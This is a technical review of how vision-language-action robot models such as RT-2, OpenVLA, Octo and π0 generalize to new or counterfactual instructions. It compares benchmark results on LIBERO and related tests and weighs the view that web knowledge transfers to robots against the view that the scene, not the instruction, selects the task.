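# How vision-language-action robot models follow or ignore new instructions

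## What a vision-language-action policy is and how a new instruction is tested

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate". It is one kind of robot *policy*, a trained function that chooses a robot's next actions from its observations and a user's instructions. Engineers usually build a VLA by taking a vision-language model and training it further on recordings of robots at work. A vision-language model is a neural network that has already learned from web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) coined the name "vision-language-action model".

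Vision-language-action models are attractive because nobody should have to demonstrate every request in advance. Some research groups report robots that carry out instructions absent from all their robot training data, while others report robots that keep performing one familiar task regardless of the instruction. These results come from similar models, and in a few cases from the same one, so they depend a good deal on how each group defined a new instruction and scored the robot's response.

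### From image and text to movement

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a typical design. An image encoder divides the camera image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small network called the projector converts those lists into the format a language model uses for words. The language model then receives a single sequence of *tokens*, some representing image patches and others representing pieces of the instruction. OpenVLA has about 7 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 970,000 robot demonstrations.

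RT-2 and OpenVLA output movement as a kind of text. Each command to the arm consists of a small shift along three axes, a small rotation about three axes and a setting for the gripper. Each of these numbers falls into one of 256 bins, and each bin has its own token, so a command becomes a short string of tokens that the model predicts as it predicts the next words of a sentence. This method is simple but slow. The largest RT-2 model, with 55 billion parameters, issued one to three commands a second.

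*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) instead adds an *action expert* to a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters. This smaller network, with 300 million parameters, takes the larger model's internal activations as input and produces continuous movements. It uses flow matching, which starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a chunk of 50 future actions. The robot can then run at up to 50 commands a second. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of output. Its vision-language part learns to predict discrete action tokens while an action expert learns the continuous movements, and training prevents the action expert's errors from altering the vision-language part.

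### What the training objective rewards

All these models learn mainly by imitation. A person steers a robot through a task, and every moment of the recording supplies an observation *o*, the instruction *ℓ* and the actions *a* that the person took next. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximize

E[ log π_θ(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*) ],

the average log-probability that the policy π assigns to the demonstrated actions. (Flow matching optimizes an approximation to this quantity.)

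Nothing in the formula rewards the use of *ℓ* when *o* is enough. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) makes the point exact with a short argument from information theory. The lowest average loss that a policy can reach with both inputs is H(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*), the uncertainty about the action that remains once one has the image and the instruction. Without the instruction it is H(*a* | *o*). The difference between them obeys

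H(*a* | *o*) − H(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*) ≤ H(*ℓ* | *o*),

where the right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction once one has seen the scene. Suppose every recording with a closed drawer in view carries the instruction "open the drawer". Then the right-hand side is zero, and a policy that ignores text fits the data as well as one that reads it. If ten instructions occur equally often in the same scene, the right-hand side is about 3.3 bits, and ignoring the text becomes expensive.

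The bound limits how much training can gain from language, but it does not prove that a trained network will ignore language, since many functions may fit the same data equally well. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* reaches that conclusion by also assuming that the policy without text is simpler than the one with text, and that training will therefore produce it. This assumption is plausible but needs to be tested, and a network that has already learned to connect words with pictures might behave differently from one trained from scratch.

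### Kinds of new instruction

An instruction can be new in several ways. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes to a task by whether they alter the image, the wording of the instruction, or how an expert would perform the task.

The mildest change is rewording, such as using a synonym for the verb or dropping the article, as in "pick up carrot". Referring to an object in a new way requires more knowledge, as when "put carrot on plate" becomes "put the orange object on the plate". In both cases the correct movement stays the same, so a policy that ignored its instruction would pass if the scene had not changed either. High scores on rewording are useful evidence that odd phrasing does not disrupt the policy, but they are poor evidence that it follows instructions.

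A new instruction can also call for different behavior. For example, a user may ask for the knife in a scene where the demonstrations always pick up the carrot. Every word can be familiar from other scenes, so that only the pairing of this instruction with this scene is new. This is a *counterfactual instruction*, one that is feasible but differs from the task demonstrated in the scene. To follow it, the robot must depart from the behavior it learned there. The same is true of a new verb, as when the robot is told to "rotate the bottle" but has only ever picked it up. A new verb may also require a motion that the robot never learned, which makes a failure harder to interpret.

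Replacing the carrot with a new object, such as a zucchini, changes the word in the instruction, the object's appearance and the shape to be gripped. This can be one of the easiest tests to pass by accident, even though it sounds like the hardest. If the zucchini lies where the carrot used to lie, a robot that repeats its usual reach will pick it up. Success is much stronger evidence that the robot followed the instruction when the carrot is still on the table.

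"Unseen" in robotics normally means absent from the robot data. The vision-language model may still have been trained on thousands of web examples of the object, and the design is meant to transfer that knowledge to the robot. Brohan and colleagues said explicitly that they expected nouns and relations to carry over from the web but did not expect new motions. Sometimes "unseen" means only absent from the data used for *fine-tuning*, the further training on a narrower set of demonstrations. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested π0 on unseen objects in *From Intention to Execution*, but they could check only the fine-tuning dataset because the data behind the original π0 are proprietary. An object in their "unseen" group may therefore have appeared in π0's earlier robot training.

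### LIBERO and the instruction tests

Many of the tests run in a simulator. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 130 simulated manipulation tasks, each with 50 demonstrations by human operators, for research on robots that learn one task after another. VLA researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks from this collection. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, choosing between two identical bowls by their position. LIBERO-Object has a different item to move in each task, and LIBERO-Long has longer tasks. In these three suites, each scene layout is used for only one task, so the image alone is almost enough to determine what the robot should do. LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects in the same arrangement for all ten tasks, so the robot needs the instruction to tell "put bowl in drawer" from "put bowl on stove". The standard evaluation repeats the training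 tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the instruction, the objects and the condition for success are the same as in training, and only the starting positions shift slightly.

The simplest test is to give the policy a blank instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this with three trained VLAs: π0, its successor π0.5, and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with a revised fine-tuning recipe. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained their own model without any text from the start.

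| Success rate (%) | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, normal instruction | 97.6 | 98.4 | 94.5 | 97.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, blank instruction | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5, normal instruction | 98.8 | 98.2 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| π0.5, blank instruction | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |
| π0, normal instruction | 96.8 | 98.8 | 85.2 | 95.8 |
| π0, blank instruction | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 |
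| Lian and colleagues, trained with text | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 |
| Lian and colleagues, trained without text | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |

Three of the four scores without text on LIBERO-Goal are about 10%, the score a robot would get by choosing randomly among ten tasks or by always doing the same one. On the other suites, a high score without text shows that the policy can complete the tasks without the instruction, but not whether it would follow a different instruction.

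A low score is also ambiguous. π0 drops to 28.0% on LIBERO-Spatial, although the model that Lian and colleagues trained without text shows that the images there contain almost everything a policy needs. Blanking the instruction does not tell us whether π0 relies more on the words or whether an empty instruction is a strange input that disturbs its movements.

One test replaces the instruction with nonsense, so the policy still receives text. Zhou and colleagues typed "xxx" instead of a request to put the salad dressing in the basket, and the robot made nearly the same movement. That movement therefore did not require the meaning of the words. But "xxx" has no correct response, and a policy that uses informative instructions could still default to the usual task when given an uninformative one.

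The most telling test is the swap, in which the experimenter leaves the scene unchanged and gives another feasible instruction, so that the text and the robot's habit point to different actions. If the robot does the new task, the instruction has changed its goal. If it does the old task, it has ignored the instruction. If it does neither, the experimenter has to find out whether it misread the instruction or lacked the skill.

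Removing an object tests whether the policy connects a word to a thing in view. Zhou and colleagues took away the salad dressing and then asked the robot for it. The gripper went to where the bottle usually stood and closed on nothing. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, the robot grasped the soup. Both results suggest a remembered movement, but these qualitative observations do not by themselves show whether the scene or the instruction triggered it. Experimenters can also remove the familiar object and leave the newly requested one. If the robot then succeeds where it had failed, it already had the necessary skill, and the familiar object had been drawing it away from the requested one.

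### Why success alone misleads

Success rates can overstate how well a policy follows instructions. As the table shows, a policy can score near 98% on LIBERO-Object with no instruction at all. Success rates can also miss cases where a policy understood the instruction but failed to carry it out. On the 50 simulated tasks in *From Intention to Execution*, a fine-tuned π0 brought its gripper close to the correct object in 84.5% of trials, grasped it in 54.4%, and completed the task in only 30.4%. Measured by success alone, many of the trials in which the robot approached the correct object would count the same as trials in which it went for the wrong one.

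Fang, Feng and colleagues therefore report two further figures in their LIBERO-CF benchmark. The *grounding rate* is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, whether or not the robot finishes the task. The *biased rate* is the share in which the robot is instructed to do something other than the original training task but still touches that task's object or completes that task. When the success rate is low, these figures help distinguish a clumsy policy, which has a high grounding rate, from one that competently performs the wrong task, which has a high biased rate.

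These figures have their own weaknesses. They need not add up to 100%, since the gripper can touch both objects in one trial. In one LIBERO-CF suite, π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of trials and the training-task object in 37.1%, so it must have touched both in at least 8%. Contact with a bottle does not show whether the robot will pick it up or rotate it, so the grounding rate is of little use for verbs and destinations. The rate also depends on how many wrong objects are within reach. In the basic scenes of *From Intention to Execution*, which contain only the object to move and the place to put it, the fine-tuned π0 approached the correct object in 99.0% of trials. With distracting objects on the table and instructions that required common sense, it did so in 38.9%.

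### What a separable goal would be

A goal is *separable* when one part of an agent sets what it pursues, and someone can change that part while the agent's perception and skills still work. For example, when someone turns a thermostat's dial to a temperature nobody has chosen before, the thermometer and boiler still work. Suppose a robot has learned to put a cup on a shelf and can reach the sink equally well. If its goal is separable, it will find and grip the cup just as well when a user asks it to put the cup in the sink.

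A VLA receives its instruction as separate text that a user can change, but changing the text does not necessarily change what the robot does. In π0, the instruction is formally one component of the observation, alongside the camera images and joint angles. The network has to learn from the demonstrations that this component specifies the task. If it can reproduce the demonstrations without using the instruction, the instruction may have almost no effect on the robot's movements.

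An intermediate possibility is that the text matters, but only as a label. Liu and colleagues found that policies given an encoding of the full task description performed no better than policies given an encoding of a bare task identifier. Those policies were not built on vision-language models, so the result does not transfer directly to VLAs, but it shows that a robot can switch between tasks without using what the words mean. Such a label can select among the training tasks but doesn't help with a new one. VLAs score about 98% on LIBERO-Goal with normal instructions, which is consistent with a separable goal but equally consistent with using the instruction only as a label to select among the ten tasks.

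## The view that knowledge from the web lets robots carry out new instructions

Several research groups report that their robots can pick up objects, or carry them to places, that were never named in the robot recordings. A robot that treated an instruction only as a label for a recorded task could not do this. The groups' explanation is that the network learns how to reach, grip, lift and put down objects from robot recordings, and learns what words refer to from images and text on the web. Because a single network learns from both, it should be able to use a grasp learned on soda cans to pick up a toy octopus, even if the octopus appears only in the web data.

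The argument for this view starts from the difference in scale between robot data and web data. For RT-2, Brohan and colleagues used recordings that 13 robots had produced over 17 months in an office kitchen. Each recording showed one of seven skills, such as picking up an object, moving it near another object or opening a drawer. Most of the web data consisted of about a billion image-text pairs, the best-matched tenth of a collection in 109 languages. On this view, people don't need to demonstrate everything that appears in the web data, which would be impossible.

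Earlier systems used language models to break a request into steps, but they left each step to a separate controller. Brohan and colleagues objected that such a controller gains nothing from web knowledge. RT-2 instead uses a single model whose movement commands are text tokens, so a training example from the robot takes the same form as a question about a picture, with the command as the answer. The robot training adds no new layers, so the same weights produce captions and arm movements.

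Web knowledge can let a robot carry out new instructions only if training on "pick up the can" and "pick up the apple" teaches the network a general rule, roughly "move the gripper to the object named in the instruction", rather than one reach for cans and another for apples. The training recordings fit both solutions. The network might learn the general rule because a vision-language model already connects nouns with regions of an image, and using that connection may be easier to learn than a separate response to every object.

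The view also predicts that web data will make little difference on tasks the robot has practiced and will not supply movements that no recording contains.

### RT-2 as the historical starting point

Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials in 2023. They built one version of RT-2 on PaLI-X, a vision-language model with 55 billion parameters, and another on PaLM-E, which has 12 billion. They trained both on a mixture of web and robot data, with robot data making up about half of the examples for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E. They mainly compared RT-2 with RT-1, a policy with 35 million parameters that learned from the same robot recordings but did not start from a vision-language model. They also tested MOO, in which a vision-language model only marks the named object with a colored pixel in the camera image and a policy of RT-1's type chooses the robot's actions.

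| Success rate (%) | RT-1 | MOO | RT-2 (PaLI-X) | RT-2 (PaLM-E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks | 92 | 75 | 91 | 93 |
| New objects, easy | 31 | 58 | 70 | 84 |
| New objects, hard | 43 | 48 | 62 | 76 |
| New backgrounds, easy | 71 | 38 | 96 | 75 |
| New backgrounds, hard | 9 | 41 | 48 | 71 |
| New environments, easy | 26 | 19 | 63 | 36 |
| New environments, hard | 14 | 3 | 35 | 33 |
| Average of the new conditions | 32 | 35 | 62 | 62 |

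As the view predicts, RT-2 did no better than RT-1 on tasks both had trained on and about twice as well on other tasks. However, the comparison does not isolate web knowledge, because the larger version of RT-2 has more than 1,500 times as many parameters as RT-1. MOO helps a little with this problem, since marking the right object alone raised success on easy new objects from 31% to 58%, although MOO did worse than RT-1 on trained tasks.

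The 62% average also includes trials without new instructions. Many of the trials with new backgrounds and environments used familiar requests such as "pick coke can", so they tested whether the robot could recognize a can on an office desk. The trials with new objects come closest to testing the claim about words, but unless another action was equally available, success on "pick wrist watch" doesn't show that the robot followed the instruction.

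Six of the ten easy instructions for new objects are like "move banana near coke can", so the scene contains at least two objects and the robot must grasp the correct one. All 21 hard instructions are "pick" followed by an object. The published list does not include what else was on the table, so the scores of 62% and 76% on the hard instructions show that RT-2 could grasp unfamiliar objects but are weaker evidence that the words guided it.

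Brohan and colleagues ran a separate set of tests that are harder to pass by accident. They wrote 38 instructions that depended on symbols, simple reasoning or recognizing people, none of which the robot data covered. They ran each instruction five times on each of four models, under matched conditions.

| Success rate (%) | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLI-X) | RT-2 (PaLM-E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 16 | 82 | 36 |
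| Reasoning | 16 | 46 | 43 |
| People | 20 | 53 | 43 |
| Average | 17 | 60 | 40 |

One group of instructions was to move a Coke can near an X, a 3 or a Y. The PaLI-X version succeeded in 14 of 15 trials (93%). If all three symbols were on the table together, as the grouping suggests, a robot that always carried the can to the same symbol would have succeeded in five. This is good evidence that the PaLI-X version used the instruction to choose the destination. RT-1, which had learned from the same demonstrations, succeeded in four trials.

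The results for the other groups are less impressive. When the robot had to take the can to one of three celebrities' photographs, the PaLI-X version succeeded in eight of 15 trials and RT-1 in three. On instructions that involved arithmetic, such as moving a banana near the sum of two plus one, the PaLI-X version of RT-2 succeeded in only 25% of trials and the smaller PaLM-E version in 35%. Brohan and colleagues attribute the PaLM-E version's higher score to its different pretraining data. That would support the view, since both versions learned from the same robot recordings, but the scores differ by only two trials out of 20.

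### What the web training contributed

Brohan and colleagues trained the PaLI-X version in several ways and repeated the tests under new conditions to separate the effects of pretraining, web data and size.

| Average success rate (%) | 5 billion parameters | 55 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on robot data | 9 | not tested |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned on robot data | 42 | 52 |
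| Pretrained, then trained on robot and web data together | 44 | 63 |

Much of the jump from 9% to 42% may have a cause other than web knowledge. RT-1 also did not start from a vision-language model, and it reached 32%. A network with 5 billion parameters is probably very hard to train from scratch on this amount of robot data.

Keeping the web data in the training mixture barely changed the smaller model's average, but its scores on individual tests changed a lot. Success rose from 24% to 60% on easy new objects, but fell from 79% to 67% on easy new backgrounds and from 50% to 29% on hard ones. In the larger model, the web data raised the average from 52% to 63% but left the score on hard new objects at 62%. Brohan and colleagues think that continued web training stops the network from forgetting what it learned before robot training. The smaller model's large gain on easy new objects fits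 that explanation. However, they ran some instructions only once, so the individual scores are noisy.

As expected, RT-2 showed no new motions. It did poorly at wiping with a towel, folding, and grasping objects by a particular part such as the handle. Some failures on a separate tabletop setup were more informative, because the robot followed the instruction to the correct object but then could not control it. A pen rolled off the table, and a banana turned unexpectedly because the robot pushed it far from its center of mass.

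Later comparisons mostly use RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter successor to RT-2 trained on Open X-Embodiment, a dataset of robot recordings from many laboratories. In 2024, OpenVLA scored higher than RT-2-X on one of two robots. π0 and its successors have since replaced both models as the leading evidence for this view.

### Octo and the limits of text knowledge alone

*Octo* (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, 2024) encodes instructions with a pretrained language model but learns to process images by training on 800,000 robot recordings. It therefore doesn't inherit any connection between words and pictures from pretraining. It isn't a VLA in the usual sense, which makes it a useful contrast.

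Ghosh and colleagues tested the small version of Octo, with 27 million parameters, on a WidowX robot arm, with ten trials for each task.

| Condition | Tasks and success rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | Carrot on plate 80%, eggplant in pot 90% | 85% |
| New objects | Bread on plate 70%, spoon on glove 90% | 80% |
| New environment | Mushroom in pot 20%, spoon on cloth 60% | 40% |
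| New skill | Flip cup on its side 10%, put block in slot 0% | 5% |

Octo's 80% on new objects seems to measure how well it matches a picture, so it should not count as evidence about language. Octo can accept a *goal image*, a picture of how the scene should look at the end, in place of an instruction. Bread on plate and spoon on glove appear as goal-image tasks in another part of the same work, with the same scores of 70% and 90%. If Octo had been given instructions instead, the 80% would be a serious problem for the view, because Octo achieved it without a vision-language model.

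The tasks would be weak tests of language in any case, because each one names an object and a destination but doesn't require a second object that the robot could pick up by mistake. Ghosh and colleagues varied the distracting objects in their main tests, but those tests used familiar tasks. The low scores on new skills are consistent with RT-2's limited ability to perform new motions.

Two further results suggest that Octo made less use of its instructions than it could have. On the WidowX tasks, its success rate was 25% higher with goal images than with instructions, though some advantage is natural because goal images contain more information about the task. Ghosh and colleagues also tried larger text encoders and fine-tuning the encoder, but more knowledge of text, without knowledge of what the words describe looks like, did not make the robot better at following instructions. They suspect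 the cause was a lack of rich and varied instructions in the recordings, only 56% of which had any instruction. If so, part of the problem was in the robot data, and using a vision-language model would not automatically fix it.

### OpenVLA and the choice between two objects

*OpenVLA* contains the cleanest early test of whether the instruction determines which object the robot goes for. The developers placed two objects in a toy kitchen sink and, from the same starting arrangement, asked the robot for one object in one trial and the other in the next. They ran ten trials for each pair of objects, two from each of five arrangements, and awarded half a point when the robot moved towards the correct object without completing the task.

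| Score out of 10 | RT-1-X | Octo | RT-2-X | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the eggplant or the red bottle into the pot | 2.5 | 4 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Lift the cheese or the red chili pepper | 1.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Put the blue cup or the pink cup on the plate | 5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 |

RT-1-X has the same design as RT-1 but was trained on the pooled recordings. A robot that ignored the instruction and always went for the same object in a given arrangement could score at most 5 points in each row. RT-1-X and Octo never scored clearly above 5. RT-2-X and OpenVLA scored above 5 in every row, so the instruction must have changed which object they approached.

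"Put eggplant into pot" was one of seven tasks that the training recordings showed in this sink. The request for the bottle was thus close to a counterfactual instruction, although the developers had rebuilt the sink in another place with similar objects. Even if OpenVLA earned all five points for the eggplant, it must have earned at least 2.5 for the bottle, so it went towards the bottle in at least three of five trials rather than simply repeating the training task.

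The gripper's starting position strengthens this result. In every demonstration from this sink, the gripper began directly above the target, so its position revealed the task and made the instruction almost unnecessary. The paired trials removed that clue by starting the gripper at a fixed point above the sink, and OpenVLA still found the correct object in most of them. It had presumably learned to do so from recordings in other scenes, some of which began with the gripper farther from the target.

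OpenVLA also reports design experiments in which the choice of vision-language model had a large effect on this ability. Two policies, one built from IDEFICS-1 and the other from LLaVA, were trained on the same robot dataset. They performed about equally well with a single object in the scene. Across five tasks in which the robot had to choose the correct object among several, the LLaVA policy's success rate was 35 percentage points higher. This result strongly supports the claim that the vision-language model supplies the connection between words and objects. It also shows that a test with one object can reveal little about instruction following.

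Robot data also matter for carrying out new instructions. After fine-tuning for a different robot arm, OpenVLA did better on tasks with several objects and instructions than a policy fine-tuned from the same vision-language model without OpenVLA's earlier robot training. On narrow tasks with one instruction, Diffusion Policy, an imitation method trained from scratch, matched or outperformed the pretrained policies.

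The developers used a second robot, the mobile one from the RT-1 and RT-2 experiments, to try seven tasks outside the training data, with five trials per task. They describe what was in every scene.

| Successes out of 5 | Other things in the scene | RT-1-X | Octo | RT-2-X | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick Pepsi can | none | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Pick banana | apple, Coke can | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
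| Pick green cup | banana, Pepsi can | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Move orange near brown chip bag | only the bag | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Place apple on plate | only the plate | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Place banana in pan | only the pan | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Move Coke can to Taylor Swift | photographs of two other celebrities | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The Pepsi can was alone on its platform, so those trials tested grasping and the effect of a new tablecloth, not language. The banana and the green cup had other objects around them, but the developers gave only one instruction in each of those scenes. A robot with some preference for bananas would also have passed, and RT-1-X succeeded in all five trials without a pretrained vision-language model. Adding distracting objects therefore tests language only if the experimenter also asks for one of them.

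In this robot's demonstrations, apples were placed near plates but never on them, so repeating the usual movement would have failed the instruction "Place apple on plate." RT-2-X and OpenVLA each succeeded in four trials, and the smaller policies succeeded in none. The pooled recordings did show other robots putting things on plates, so the VLAs probably applied a relation they had already learned to a new scene.

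The advantage from web training was smaller on the tasks the developers chose to test understanding of meaning. These tasks were again set at the sink and involved unfamiliar objects or requests, such as moving a toy skull to the drying rack, lifting a roll of tape or taking grapes out of a pot. Out of 40 points, RT-2-X earned 15.5, OpenVLA 14.5, RT-1-X 10.5 and Octo none. RT-1-X beat both VLAs on the grapes task. The scores depend on physical skill as well as understanding, since most policies struggled to grip the ring-shaped tape and often pushed the gripper into its hole. The objection about missing alternatives may also apply to the grapes task, because the developers describe the grapes lying in a steel pot and mention nothing else the robot could have taken out.

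OpenVLA's scores date from 2024. Later that year, Black and colleagues trained OpenVLA on their own data and found that π0 beat it by a wide margin on tasks such as folding shirts and clearing tables. They attributed the gap to OpenVLA's inability to predict a chunk of future actions, so the result mostly reflects how well the models controlled movement. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduced OpenVLA's direct successor, OpenVLA-OFT, which produces continuous actions. An extended version feeds a summary of the instruction directly into the image encoders.

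### π0 and π0.5

π0's own language evaluation used crowded scenes. Black and colleagues fine-tuned the model for three household jobs and ran ten trials of each. In one condition, a person told the robot step by step which object to pick up and where to put it.

| Job | Objects | Instructions in one trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing a table | 12 | about 30 |
| Setting a table | 7 | about 20 |
| Bagging groceries | 7 | about 14 |

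With that many objects in view, the robot had many chances to choose the wrong one. π0 followed the instructions significantly more accurately than π0-small, a comparison model that did not start from a vision-language model. π0 also performed better with step-by-step guidance than with a single general command such as "bag the groceries", while π0-small gained nothing overall from the same guidance. The extra guidance could not have helped π0 if the words had no effect on it.

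Black and colleagues acknowledge that size might explain part of the difference, since π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and π0-small has 470 million. They could not easily avoid this problem, because a large model is hard to train without the pretrained start. The evaluation also provides little evidence about new instructions, because they had fine-tuned π0 for these same jobs, on short recordings with instructions that named objects and places. It shows that π0 could switch between practiced steps on request.

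In a clearer test, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained π0's successor, *π0.5*, to control mobile robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first training phase showed mobile robots doing household work. The rest came from other robots and from web data, including captions, questions about pictures and the locations of household objects.

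The design of π0.5 makes the division of labor explicit. Given a general request *ℓ* such as "put away the dishes" and an observation *o*, the model first writes a short subtask *ℓ̂*, such as "pick up the plate", and then predicts the actions *a* from that subtask:

π(*a*, *ℓ̂* | *o*, *ℓ*) = π(*a* | *o*, *ℓ̂*) π(*ℓ̂* | *o*, *ℓ*).

The original request affects the movement only through the subtask. Web data can improve the choice of subtask, and robot data can improve its execution, within the same network. But the formula does not guarantee that the robot will follow the subtask, because the action part also receives the camera images.

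To test how well the robot followed instructions, the researchers asked it to take particular objects from a kitchen counter and put them in a drawer or a sink. The objects came from both categories in the training data and new ones. The researchers separately scored how often the robot selected the named object and how often it put that object in the right place. The first score resembles the grounding rate.

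Leaving out the web data made π0.5 significantly worse at finding objects from new categories by name. It made no statistically significant difference on four longer, familiar household tasks, such as making a bed or putting dishes in the sink, with ten trials per task. The robot data were the same with and without the web data, so this comparison is better evidence for the view than the one between RT-2 and RT-1.

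Varied robot data seem to teach the network to use its knowledge of words, as well as how to move. In another experiment, the researchers varied the number of locations in the mobile robot's data from 3 to 104, while keeping the number of distinct training samples the same. With more locations, the robot selected the named object more often, even when the object came from a new category, though it improved faster on familiar categories. The researchers think the model becomes more general because each new home brings new household items. Removing the data from other robots also hurt language following on both familiar and new categories.

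The strongest current evidence for this view comes from π0.7, a 2026 model by Ai and colleagues that uses still broader training. But the π0.5 kitchen experiment and most of the RT-2 and OpenVLA tests did not check whether the robot would follow an instruction that conflicts with a strong habit. In a new home, the robot has never seen the layout paired with one particular task, so the scene does little to prompt anything other than what the user asks for. In familiar scenes where only one task had been demonstrated, both OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 have often failed when experimenters swapped the instruction.

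## The view that the scene, not the instruction, selects the task

When every demonstration in a scene shows the same task, a robot can learn what to do there without using the instruction. Several research groups argue that VLAs take this *vision shortcut*, inferring the task from the scene instead of from the instruction. The resulting behavior is *instruction neglect*, in which the robot does much the same thing, usually the training task, whatever the instruction.

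Fang and colleagues, who built the LIBERO-CF benchmark, express the idea with Bayes' rule:

P(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*) ∝ P(*a* | *o*) · P(*ℓ* | *a*, *o*).

The first factor on the right is the probability of an action given the scene alone. The second measures how well the instruction fits that action. Suppose the demonstrations make reaching for the soup 99 times as likely as reaching for the tomato sauce, given the scene alone. If someone asks for the sauce, the robot will probably still reach for the soup unless the request fits reaching for the sauce more than 99 times as well as it fits reaching for the soup. A trained network doesn't necessarily calculate anything like this, but the formula shows that an instruction can make the requested action more likely without making it the most likely one.

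### Changing one part of a familiar task

Zhou and colleagues argued in 2025 that the scene, not the instruction, selected the task for policies that scored above 90% on the standard LIBERO evaluation. In their LIBERO-PRO tests, neither the nonsense instruction nor the missing salad dressing changed the robot's movement much.

OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 were tested for 50 trials per task, with one part of each LIBERO task changed at a time. Changing the objects' starting positions or the task itself reduced success from above 90% to nearly zero, and to 0.0% in the worst cases. The largest exception was π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal, which still succeeded in 38% of trials after the objects moved, while OpenVLA and π0 failed every trial. The effects of changing the objects' appearance, the instruction's wording or the background varied more between models.

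Of these changes, only the modified task tests whether the robot will do something different on request. In the position tests, OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, and π0.5 stopped at about 0.4. The gripper kept going to the old location. The robot may have correctly identified the requested object and still failed to find it. It is also making poor use of the image, which fits poorly with the claim that vision controls everything.

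### Rewording and translation

A policy that ignored its instruction would succeed just as often after the instruction was reworded. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the LIBERO instructions in richer, more complex language and separately tested six other changes, including changes to the camera's viewpoint and the arm's starting pose. Across ten policies, rewording lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second smallest drop of the seven. Moving the camera lowered it by about 62 points.

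| Success rate (%) | Unchanged | Reworded instruction | New camera viewpoint | New starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 26.8 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 81.5 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 61.0 | 15.8 | 6.6 |

Fei and colleagues considered three explanations for the small effect on OpenVLA-OFT: the model might understand varied language, match a few keywords, or make little use of the text. They thought keyword matching unlikely because the model did nearly as well when a commonsense description replaced the keyword. They settled on the third after finding that a blank instruction left its success on LIBERO-Object largely unchanged.

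Their own figures do not support the claim that the policies ignore instructions completely, though. Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA's score by 49.7 points and π0's by 33.2 points while the scene and the task stayed the same, so the new words must have affected what those policies did.

Translating the instructions has a similar effect. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) gives OpenVLA-OFT's success rates with the LIBERO instructions in English and nine other languages. For comparison, the bottom row of the table repeats Fang and colleagues' results with a blank instruction.

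| OpenVLA-OFT, success rate (%) | Object | Long | Spatial | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.4 | 94.5 | 97.6 | 97.9 |
| Nine other languages | 73.2–97.8 | 65.0–84.4 | 49.2–64.0 | 6.4–15.2 |
| Blank | 98.2 | 85.0 | 83.2 | 10.0 |

On LIBERO-Spatial, every translation did worse than no instruction at all. Text that the policy could not use properly still interfered with its movements.

The table also casts doubt on a finding in *LIBERO-Plus*. Fei and colleagues reported that blanking the instruction caused a significant drop only on LIBERO-Long, which they attributed to long tasks needing more guidance. When Fang and colleagues tested the same model, success collapsed on LIBERO-Goal instead. The translations show the same pattern, as expected when LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks share a scene.

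Newer policies cope better with rewording. *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a policy that learns to predict how the scene will change as well as how to act. It succeeded in 91.2% of the LIBERO-Plus trials with reworded instructions and 87.8% of all trials with any kind of change, compared with 85.7% for π0.5. But success with reworded instructions does not show that a robot can switch tasks on request.

### Impossible requests

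In *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave robots instructions they could not carry out. Their benchmark, ICBench, changes a word or two in the instructions for 30 LIBERO tasks but leaves the scenes unchanged. The robot might be told to "pick up the white bowl" when every bowl in view is black, or to put something under a surface instead of on it. The researchers ran each version 50 times and kept the original condition for success, so a run counted as a success if the robot performed the training task anyway.

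The measure is the policy's success rate with the normal instruction minus the rate at which it still carries out the training task when given an impossible request. A result near zero means the altered words made little or no difference. A policy that never carried out the training task when given an impossible request would get a result equal to its normal success rate.

| Success at the training task, LIBERO-Spatial (%) | π0 | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
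|---|---|---|---|
| Normal instruction | 96.8 | 97.4 | 97.6 |
| Wrong color for the object | 90.4 | 96.2 | 97.8 |
| Wrong color for the destination | 96.2 | 97.8 | 96.4 |
| Both colors wrong | 89.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
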